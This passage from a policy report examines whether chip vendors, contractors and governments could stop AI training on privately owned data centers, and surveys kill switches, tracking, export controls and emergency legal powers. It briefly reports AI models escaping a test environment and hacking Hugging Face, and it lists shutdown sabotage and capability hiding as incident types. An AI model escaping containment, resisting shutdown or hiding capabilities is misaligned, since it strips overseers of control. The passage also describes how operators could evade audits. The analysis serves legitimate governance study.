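| Cooling service | Pumps and chillers run until one fails, and then chips slow down or shut off | Usually after months |
| Replacement parts | Broken chips and servers stay broken | Over months and years |
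| Network equipment support | Links keep working, but faults take longer to fix | Over months |
| Software licences | Most programs keep running, though the owner may lose the right to use them | When the licence ends |
| Security fixes | Newly discovered flaws stay open | At the next serious flaw |
| Drivers and signed firmware | Installed versions keep working, but newer software may not run on them | At the next upgrade |

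Batteries can limit the damage from a power failure. If each of the 720 Megapacks at SpaceX's Memphis hub holds about 4 megawatt-hours, together they could run Colossus 2 for a little over two hours. That is enough time to save a checkpoint and shut down properly, but not to finish a training run. A site with its own turbines still needs a steady supply of gas, because it can't store much.

A liquid-cooled rack can overheat within minutes if its pumps stop. But the pumps still work after a maintenance company quits, and the owner can usually find another contractor. Much network equipment also keeps working without its supplier, and several companies make cables and optical parts, though switches also depend on their maker's software.

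A driver is the software through which an operating system controls a GPU, and firmware is software stored on the GPU. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware that carries the company's digital signature, so an owner can't write a replacement. However, the GPU checks the signature without contacting Nvidia and keeps using the version it has. Nvidia would also struggle to withhold drivers from one customer, because anyone can download most of them from its website.

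The owner would probably lose more from missing future software updates than from broken chips. In six months, updates like those for the GB300 can raise a cluster's output by far more than broken chips would lower it. The owner's engineers could write some of these updates themselves, perhaps with AI agents, and much AI software is open source.

Licences are mostly a legal problem. Ordinary Nvidia drivers keep working after a support contract ends, though an owner that broke the terms could be sued for continuing to use them. One exception is Nvidia's software for sharing a GPU among several virtual machines, which cuts performance if it doesn't find a licence. Frontier training doesn't need this software because it gives whole GPUs to a single job.

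Losing access to security fixes wouldn't stop the cluster either, but it would make it easier for someone to steal a model or sabotage the machines. An owner can reduce this risk by keeping a training cluster off the public internet, though this is harder to do with machines that serve users.

### Whether Nvidia can switch off a chip it has sold

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator wanted to know whether the chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to gain access. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., repeated the company's denial in August.

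NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that any of the company's GPUs have kill switches or backdoors. It argues that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a single point to attack. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system. The security risk is a good reason for NVIDIA not to build a kill switch, but it doesn't give customers a way to check that none exists.

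Chip smuggling provides some independent evidence that Nvidia can't disable its chips remotely. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that computers containing its chips are being smuggled into China. If Nvidia could disable those chips, US officials would have had good reason to demand that it do so. Years of smuggling therefore make it less likely that the capability exists, although a government might conceivably keep one secret for an emergency.

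A firmware update could add a kill switch. Nvidia signs the updates, and customers can't inspect all of the code. But the owner decides when to install an update. The owner can try it on a few servers first, or refuse it and accept the security risk.

### What Nvidia's tracking software does

Nvidia has a service called Fleet Intelligence that monitors chips after delivery. The customer installs a program on each server, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. In December 2025, Nvidia said the service was optional and that the software could not change a GPU's settings.

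According to Nvidia, the service can also check for tampering, daily or on demand, but only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Nvidia's servers compare the result with expected values and return a pass or a fail. An owner of H100s can use the monitoring but not the tampering check.

Failing Nvidia's check doesn't turn a chip off. But an owner that sets up its systems to load a model only after Nvidia's servers return a pass couldn't load the model if Nvidia stopped responding, even though the chips would still work. An owner that wants independence should keep a way to run its models without the check.

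The service uses server readings and signal travel times to locate a chip, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Light covers about 125 miles of fiber in a millisecond, so a server that replies within a third of a millisecond must be within about 20 miles. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to identify a country in most cases, but not a building.

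On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service, but gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the US Commerce Department uses the service's records in audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that chips had not moved, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. At the time, the service covered just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number at Colossus 2.

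The announcement doesn't apply to a US developer with its own cluster in the United States. Even a foreign neocloud could delete the program and keep its chips running, though Nvidia might then refuse to sell it more chips.

Nvidia has other ways to pressure neoclouds. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia can take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. This is presumably a contractual right, which Nvidia would use by collecting hardware or redirecting a shipment. It would be of little use against a cluster that was already running.

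### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for any covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism would have to allow, as far as practicable, "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

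The mechanism need not be in the chip. U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists several options:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips
- location checks that measure a chip's signals to a trusted server
- other methods that the commerce secretary approves

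An amendment drafted in August 2025 called specifically for location verification before export (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The March 2026 text lets the Commerce Department choose the method.

The industry worries most about the signal-based option, which would require a GPU to report its location when it came online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's own staff seem to have been more confident. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said they told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

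Audits could be easier to evade. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection applies to inspections in general, and a good regulator could address it by choosing unpredictable dates.

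The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026 but had not passed. Senate leaders had planned since July to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the plan, an endorsement that Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls significant. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one the measure needed to join the package.

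Some lawmakers had wanted devices that could disable chips remotely if an adversary used them illegally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The options in the draft bill are limited to finding out where a chip is or who controls it.

| Function | Status in early December 2026 | Could it stop a US owner's cluster? |
|---|---|---|
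| Health monitoring and tampering checks | In use, optional for US customers | No, unless the owner makes its own systems depend on them |
| Compulsory location checks for foreign neoclouds | Announced, with no start date | No |
| Checks on exported chips under the Chip Security Act | Before Congress | No, and they would not cover chips that stay in the US |
| Remote disabling | Proposed by some lawmakers, and Nvidia says its chips lack it | Yes, if a vendor built it |

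Location checks could be a step toward remote disabling. A chip that only reports its position keeps working when the reports stop. To disable chips remotely, Nvidia would need firmware that shuts a chip down unless it receives a new signed permission every few weeks. Nvidia already has the keys and servers to issue these permissions. But chips sold without this firmware would need an update that their owners could refuse, so a rule requiring the firmware would mainly affect future clusters.

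### How TPUs differ

Google began selling TPUs as hardware in 2026, and by October some were running in Meta's data centers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Meta and Anthropic, the two best-known outside users of TPUs, compete with Google, so it has more reason than Nvidia to withhold support.

A TPU owner also has fewer other sources of repairs and parts than an owner of Nvidia chips. Dell, Supermicro and others build Nvidia servers, dozens of neoclouds know how to repair them, and dealers sell used ones. An owner that lost Nvidia's support could buy spare H100s from a bankrupt neocloud. Nothing similar exists for TPUs, because until recently nearly all of them stayed in Google's own data centers. Google links up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in one group, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, and another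 supplier's network equipment might not work with them.

The software is less closed than the hardware. Developers program TPUs with JAX, Google's open-source system, or TorchTPU, which is meant for programs written in the widely used PyTorch. An owner could keep using and changing the public code. But Google supplies the lower-level software that controls the chip, and few engineers outside Google know it well. Anthropic's engineers are probably among those few, since the company has used TPUs for years.

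For some users, Google's partners also run the machines. The Information reports that Google worked with Fluidstack to deliver TPUs to Anthropic after talks with other neoclouds failed. Fluidstack's staff could presumably lock Anthropic out as quickly as a cloud provider could, regardless of the lease's terms on who may use the chips. Meta already runs its own data centers, so it is probably much less exposed.

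Google has also created a TPU cloud company with the investment firm Blackstone. Its chief executive, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, had worked at Google since 2003, according to Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). Customers will rent computing power from the new company instead of Google, but they could still be cut off.

Google is trying to make TPUs easier to run without it. In November 2026 it added two models that suit private data centers better than the cloud, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026). Google also has a growing financial interest in keeping outside users happy. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) expect that by 2029 Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind.

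Google has not published enough about these installations to show whether they need regular contact with its servers. A buyer can find out by disconnecting a site from the internet for a week, restarting the machines and running a training job, and should fix anything that fails before relying on the cluster. The same test is also worth running on an Nvidia cluster, and it might have exposed the kind of hidden dependence that brought down Railway.

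### How fast a cluster would wear out

An owner of 100,000 H100s that couldn't get replacements would still have about 92% of them after a year if every fault in a GPU or its memory destroyed the chip. This assumes that faults occur at the rate seen in Llama 3's training, one per 107,000 chip-hours, which makes a chip's chance of surviving the year's 8,760 hours *e*^(−8,760/107,000).

This calculation assumes that the chips run continuously, that they fail independently, and that the failure rate doesn't change with age. It also assumes that technicians can move working GPUs between servers and maintain the servers, network and cooling.

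Many GPU faults aren't permanent, so 92% is probably too low. A more optimistic case assumes that a restart clears 73% of faults, the share in the 256-GPU study, though that figure also includes software problems. The most pessimistic case in the table assumes that chips last two years on average. This is the upper end of the one-to-two-year lifespan under heavy heat stress that Open Source For You's *Nvidia Unveils Open Source Agent For Deep GPU Health Monitoring* attributes to Princeton researchers.

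| Assumption | Working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of faults clear after a restart | 97,800 | 95,700 | 93,600 |
| Every fault destroys a chip | 92,100 | 84,900 | 78,200 |
| Chips last two years on average | 60,700 | 36,800 | 22,300 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the A100s and V100s that companies have kept in service for six years or more. Some of those fleets presumably received spare parts, but if most chips had failed within two years, few of the originals would have lasted that long. The number still working after three years is more likely to be between 78,000 and 94,000, unless the chips start to wear out faster in their third year.

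Good repair work matters more than this range suggests, because a large training job normally uses whole servers of eight GPUs. If every fault destroyed a GPU and technicians never moved working GPUs between servers, only 52% of servers would have all eight working after one year, and 14% after three. An owner without skilled technicians could lose most of its training capacity while most of its GPUs still worked.

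An owner can also buy spares in advance. To keep 100,000 H100s running for three years at the higher failure rate, it would need about 24,600 spares, which would cost $600 million to $740 million at recent used prices. At the lower rate, 6,600 would be enough.

### Whether suppliers could stop an owner

Chip vendors can't stop dangerous work quickly, as a cloud provider can. If Nvidia withdrew all support on the first day of a 90-day training run, the cluster would lose about 2% of its chips before the run ended, even if every fault were permanent. The developer could then use the finished model for years.

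An outside operator could act much faster, because its staff control the machines. A power company could also act quickly, but it normally has to keep serving a customer that pays and follows the rules, unless a government with the legal authority orders a disconnection. A contractor that maintains pumps or switches could cause trouble over several months, but the owner would have time to replace it.

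Vendors' main power over an owner comes from the chips it hasn't bought yet. If the world's AI computing power kept tripling each year, a cluster that never grew would fall to a twenty-seventh of its original share in three years, even if no chip failed. With the higher failure rate in the table, it would fall to about a thirty-fifth. Being refused new chips would hurt an owner far more than losing old ones to failure. A developer hoping to stay at the frontier might give in to a threat to withhold new chips while its existing cluster was still almost intact, but one content with its current model could ignore the threat.

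## Legal powers to halt AI work at a privately owned data center

A government can order a developer to stop work even when no supplier can force it to. In June 2026, the US government used export rules to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But no existing US law clearly allows officials to stop a training run at a privately owned data center because they think the model is dangerous. The closest powers cover wartime production, foreign threats, communications, air pollution and electricity shortages. Proposals in Washington and London would add emergency shutdown powers, but mainly for models already in use.

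### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, both were versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group of customers.

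The letter followed a US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

The order applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

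Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let selected organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious use. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

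The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation that lets the department tell a single company that an export needs a licence because a foreign military intelligence service might obtain it. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a new rule.

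Mayer Brown considers several parts of the order unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter also covered foreign nationals everywhere, although the regulation concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

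An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Lifting the controls probably left the court little to decide, so the department's claim to this power remains largely untested.

### Why ownership would not have avoided the order

The letter bound Anthropic as the developer, regardless of whose computers ran the models. Owning data centers therefore doesn't protect a developer from an order restricting whom it may serve. If Google had received the same letter about a Gemini model, it would also have had to block foreign users, even on its own TPUs, and would have had the same trouble identifying them.

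The order did not stop training, because export rules apply only when something leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. American engineers who train a new model on computers in Tennessee are not exporting anything. The letter also named two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training others on any machines.

A broader letter could still slow a training run by limiting who may work on it. If the department treated an unfinished model as controlled technology, foreign employees would need a licence to handle it. Export rules generally exempt permanent residents, but AI companies also employ many researchers on temporary visas. The June letter barred such employees at Anthropic from using Mythos 5 for two weeks. A developer that lost much of its training team this way might have to pause the run, even without an order to stop.

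### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct private companies in the interest of national defense. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more, not to stop work. But *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which analyzes that threat, also helps answer whether a president could use the Act to halt work.

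The best-established power lets the government require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. A president could use it to order so much computing from a developer that none was left for training. This would be easiest with a company that already rents out computers, as Google and SpaceX do. Companies may normally refuse an order for a service they don't supply, so a developer that kept its whole cluster for its own use would have grounds to object.

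The Act also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defense requires. Officials could argue that a cluster is a facility and set a condition that its owner stop training a certain model. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that presidents had barely used this power since the Korean War. Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim vast new authority.

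The closest precedent is the War Production Board's 1942 order closing nonessential gold mines, issued under a law with similar wording about allocation. The board wanted the miners and their equipment to go to more useful work, such as mining copper. Because AI chips are scarce, a president could make much the same argument today for using a cluster for defense work. The case for making the chips sit idle would be weaker, because nobody would be allocating them to anything.

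A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which the court can do within days. Willfully disobeying the order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

The Act's main powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft government funding bill, moved that date to December 11. The bill Congress passed still contained an extension, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The bill became law on September 2, according to the dates in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

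Congress therefore has to renew the powers again almost immediately. A December 8 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would fund the government until March 19, 2027. Lawmakers could use that bill or the annual defense bill to extend the Act. They used the defense bill in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A separate bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the powers by five years. The Act could lapse again, as it did from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

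### Foreign threats and communications

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions and freeze property. An order can take effect as soon as it is signed, and anyone who deliberately violates it can face up to 20 years in prison. If the president froze a developer's property, its bank, power company and gas supplier would have to stop dealing with it, which would soon shut down its data center.

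But the emergency must come at least substantially from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. The Act would work much better against a Chinese company's data center in the United States than against one of Meta's. To use it against an American developer, officials might point to the developer's foreign investors or lenders, or to evidence that spies were about to steal a model. They would find it very hard to describe a training accident at a data center in Ohio as a foreign threat.

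Courts have also limited the Act. In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had exempted information and informational materials from it. A developer could claim the same exemption for a model that produces text. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the main tariffs President Trump had imposed under the Act, so judges would probably be skeptical of another unusual use of it.

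Section 706 of the Communications Act is more direct, but it covers communications rather than computing. After proclaiming a war or the threat of one, the president may close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed. In a lesser emergency, the president may close radio stations but not wired facilities.

A data center's fiber connections plausibly count as wire communication under a wartime provision written for telegraph and telephone networks. Closing them would immediately cut off the model's users. It would also stop a training run spread over several campuses, but a run inside a single building could continue because its chips communicate over the owner's internal network. To halt work inside the building, officials would have to persuade a court that the provision also covers the computers connected to the fiber.

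### Cutting off the electricity

Regulators can shut off some data centers' generators in a pollution emergency. Under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency may sue to stop emissions that pose an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue an immediate order that lasts up to 60 days, or longer if the agency sues within that time. In May 2021 it used this power to shut down the Limetree Bay oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands.

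This power could stop a cluster that runs mainly on gas turbines, as Colossus 2 did in mid-2026. A site with a full grid connection could keep running without the turbines. The power also applies only if the danger comes from the air pollution. If officials shut down turbines because they feared the model, the owner could present evidence of that motive in court and would have a good chance of winning.

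A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires utilities to be able to curtail power to sites of 75 megawatts or more that connect after the end of 2025. Utilities may do so when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders power cuts to prevent a wider blackout. The customer must have any necessary equipment in place before it connects.

A power cut like this would not normally last long. During the severe winter storm of February 2021, the outages ERCOT ordered lasted nearly three days. The law does not let the governor keep a data center off because of what it is computing. If legislators later decided to allow that, they would have to change the legal conditions for using the switch, but the equipment would already be in place.

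### What the courts would allow

A president who found no suitable statute might claim an inherent power to protect the country. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952, ruling 6–3 that President Truman could not take over most of the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Truman had ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

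Under Truman, the Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions for using it. That part of the Act ended on June 30, 1953, according to a note in U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950). A president today therefore has less statutory power to seize a factory or data center than Truman had.

The justices also gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 to reject a seizure power. If Congress voted down a bill to let officials shut down AI models, a president who then ordered a shutdown anyway would be in a weaker legal position than before the vote. A bill that expired because Congress ran out of time would matter less.

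The Takings Clause of the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, but it usually doesn't prevent the government from acting. If the government took over Colossus 2 for its own work, it would probably owe the data center's rental value. At October's price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, that would be about $73 million a day, or $6.6 billion for 90 days.

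The government might not have to compensate a data center's owner for ordering work there to stop. When it ordered gold mines to close in 1942, their owners sued for compensation and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. That order was temporary and issued in wartime, so a permanent ban that left a $36 billion cluster nearly worthless would give its owner a stronger claim.

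Officials may get what they want without a valid order. Truman's government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and a halt that long would badly disrupt a 90-day training run. A threat or even a request can be enough. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat made Anthropic change its behavior. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the process less than optimal.

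A developer that owns its data center can at least refuse a government request to halt work and make the government cite a law that authorizes it. A cloud customer may not get that chance, because its provider can comply by cutting off service.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order a developer to slow or shut down a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

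The bipartisan kill-switch bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, $100 million pays for about 17,000 H100s for 90 days. Training on all of Colossus 2 would reach that amount in 33 hours, so any frontier training run would easily exceed it. The revenue threshold leaves a larger gap, because a well-funded company could train a very powerful model, sell nothing, and not be covered.

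Covered developers would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users and shut a model down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include:

- unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- hiding a capability from monitoring
- a loss of control over the model

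The secretary could start by limiting how fast the model runs, how much computing power it gets or who may use it, and go as far as a full shutdown. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

Defying an emergency shutdown order would carry a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $222 million a day in October 2026, so the maximum fine would take only 9% of it. A developer concerned only with money might pay the fine rather than switch off its main product. But the government could also ask a court to order compliance, and executives who ignored the court could go to jail.

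The emergency power applies only to deployed models. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so Tom's Hardware concludes that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would apparently not trigger the power. These limits rule out its use during much of the period when a developer might first discover that a model is dangerous. An official who learned of an alarming result halfway through a training run would have to persuade the developer to stop or wait for it to release the model.

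The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Another obstacle is the administration's worry about how such powers look abroad. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to counter talk of a US "kill switch" over American technology.

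### Alex Sobel's amendment in the UK

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system it runs, in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, drafted the proposal as an addition to the bill, which sets security rules for data centers and other essential services.

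The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving the order.

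Operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency drills. Failing to meet these duties would be a crime. If officials reasonably believed that an operator was committing this crime or was about to, they could close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

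Andrea Miotti, head of Control AI, which campaigned for the amendment, said it would also help if someone were developing dangerous superintelligent AI in Britain. The amendment's text only partly supports this, because it covers AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, and an unreleased model is normally available to neither. A minister could stop such a model's training only if it shared a data center with a system that had caused an emergency.

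Eleven other members of Parliament supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly published *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Backbench amendments rarely pass without ministers' support. The House of Commons debated the amendment with many others on June 16, 2026, and sent the bill to the House of Lords the next day. A Lords committee examined the bill in early September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

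Even without Sobel's amendment, Part 4 of the bill would let ministers give directions to regulated companies, including data center operators, in the interests of national security. A minister might use that power to order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system. But the bill is meant to protect networks from attack, so the power would be much better suited to stopping a model that was hacking hospitals than one that had only worried its developers.

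In the same Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the order against Anthropic as a reason to worry about Britain's dependence on American suppliers (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Britain could close a data center on its own soil, but it had no say when the US government cut British users off from a model.

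### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The EU already has a law that lets officials take a model off the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, with revenue of $81 billion a year, could owe about $2.4 billion, equal to four months of the maximum daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act.

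The Commission can demand documents and test the model before it decides. It may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept binding commitments instead, much as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic. The process would probably take weeks or months.

The Act governs the European market, wherever the developer's computers are. It generally exempts research and development on a model before its release. If the Commission withdrew Grok from that market, SpaceX would lose Grok's European users but could continue to train the next version in Memphis.

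### Whom each power binds

| Power | Whom it binds | How fast it acts | How officials could check | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter | Developer | The same day | Try the public service and inspect access records | Only by excluding foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Developer or site owner | Days, or longer if a court suspends the order | Inspect records of which jobs ran | Possibly, but the use is untested |
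| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Developer and its US suppliers, including the utility | On signature | Check payments and deliveries | Yes, if the threat and the property have foreign links |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Site owner or network company | Probably within hours of a proclamation | Test the connection | Only if the run needs outside links |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | Owner of the generators | At once, for up to 60 days | Look for heat and exhaust | Only if the site relies on those generators |
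| Texas Senate Bill 6 | Utility, which curtails the site | Minutes | Read the meter | Yes, for hours or days, without on-site power |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Developer | On the secretary's order | Try the service and inspect operating records | Not of an undeployed model |
| Sobel's amendment (proposed) | Data center operator | On the minister's order | Visit or close the site | Only at a site involved in an emergency |
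| EU AI Act | Developer that offers the model in the EU | Probably weeks or months | Test the model and demand documents | No |

The fastest legal powers are the least suited to halting AI work. Texas, for example, can cut off a data center's electricity in minutes, but only to protect the grid.

### Finding a site and stopping it

Supporters of physical enforcement can point out that a frontier cluster is very hard to hide from satellites or passers-by. A government can also ask utilities and gas companies which sites use the most energy. A developer could not move hundreds of thousands of chips to another building before officials arrived.

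A utility can cut power to a data center that relies on the grid. At xAI's plant in Southaven, officials would also have to stop the gas supply or enter the grounds and turn off the turbines, and batteries could then keep the chips running for about two hours. In either case, an outsider could easily confirm the shutdown, because the cooling fans would stop and the heat would disappear from infrared images.

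Cutting the power would stop the suspected training run, but it would also shut down every product and cut off every customer on the same machines. Officials might hesitate to do that to a cluster the military uses, and the Pentagon has told a court that it depends on Grok.

Cutting the power to a data center stops a training run but doesn't remove the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 16 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A company with one large cluster might have nowhere to continue the run, but Google or Meta could resume it at another campus, so an order would have to cover every site and every copy of the model. American officials could not use force at a site abroad, although they could threaten the company's executives and property in the United States.

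An owner that cooperates can do much better, because its engineers can find the right job, save a checkpoint and stop the work in minutes without disturbing anything else. Even when Truman seized the steel mills, his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, asked the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government.

If the owner refused to comply, the government could still use force. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of the company's Chicago offices because he had defied a wartime labor order. Removing a data center's managers would be just as simple, but running the site without them would be harder because few people outside the company would know which computing jobs were safe to leave on. The government would probably have to choose between shutting everything down and bringing in engineers from a rival developer.

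Owners would rarely openly defy a court order to halt work, because a court can fine a company heavily and jail its executives for contempt. The greater danger is that an owner appears to comply, then starts a similar job under another name. Power use would not reveal the switch, so officials would need access to the owner's job records, and they would have to arrange that access before an emergency.

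## Owners that rent their clusters to rivals

A developer that owns its cluster can rent it to other developers, which gives it the power to cut them off. SpaceX began renting to other developers three months after it absorbed xAI on February 2, 2026. Its tenants now include Anthropic and Google, both of which compete with its Grok models. SpaceX can therefore switch off some of the machines that run Anthropic's Claude, a power that no cloud company has over Grok.

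### How SpaceX became a cloud provider

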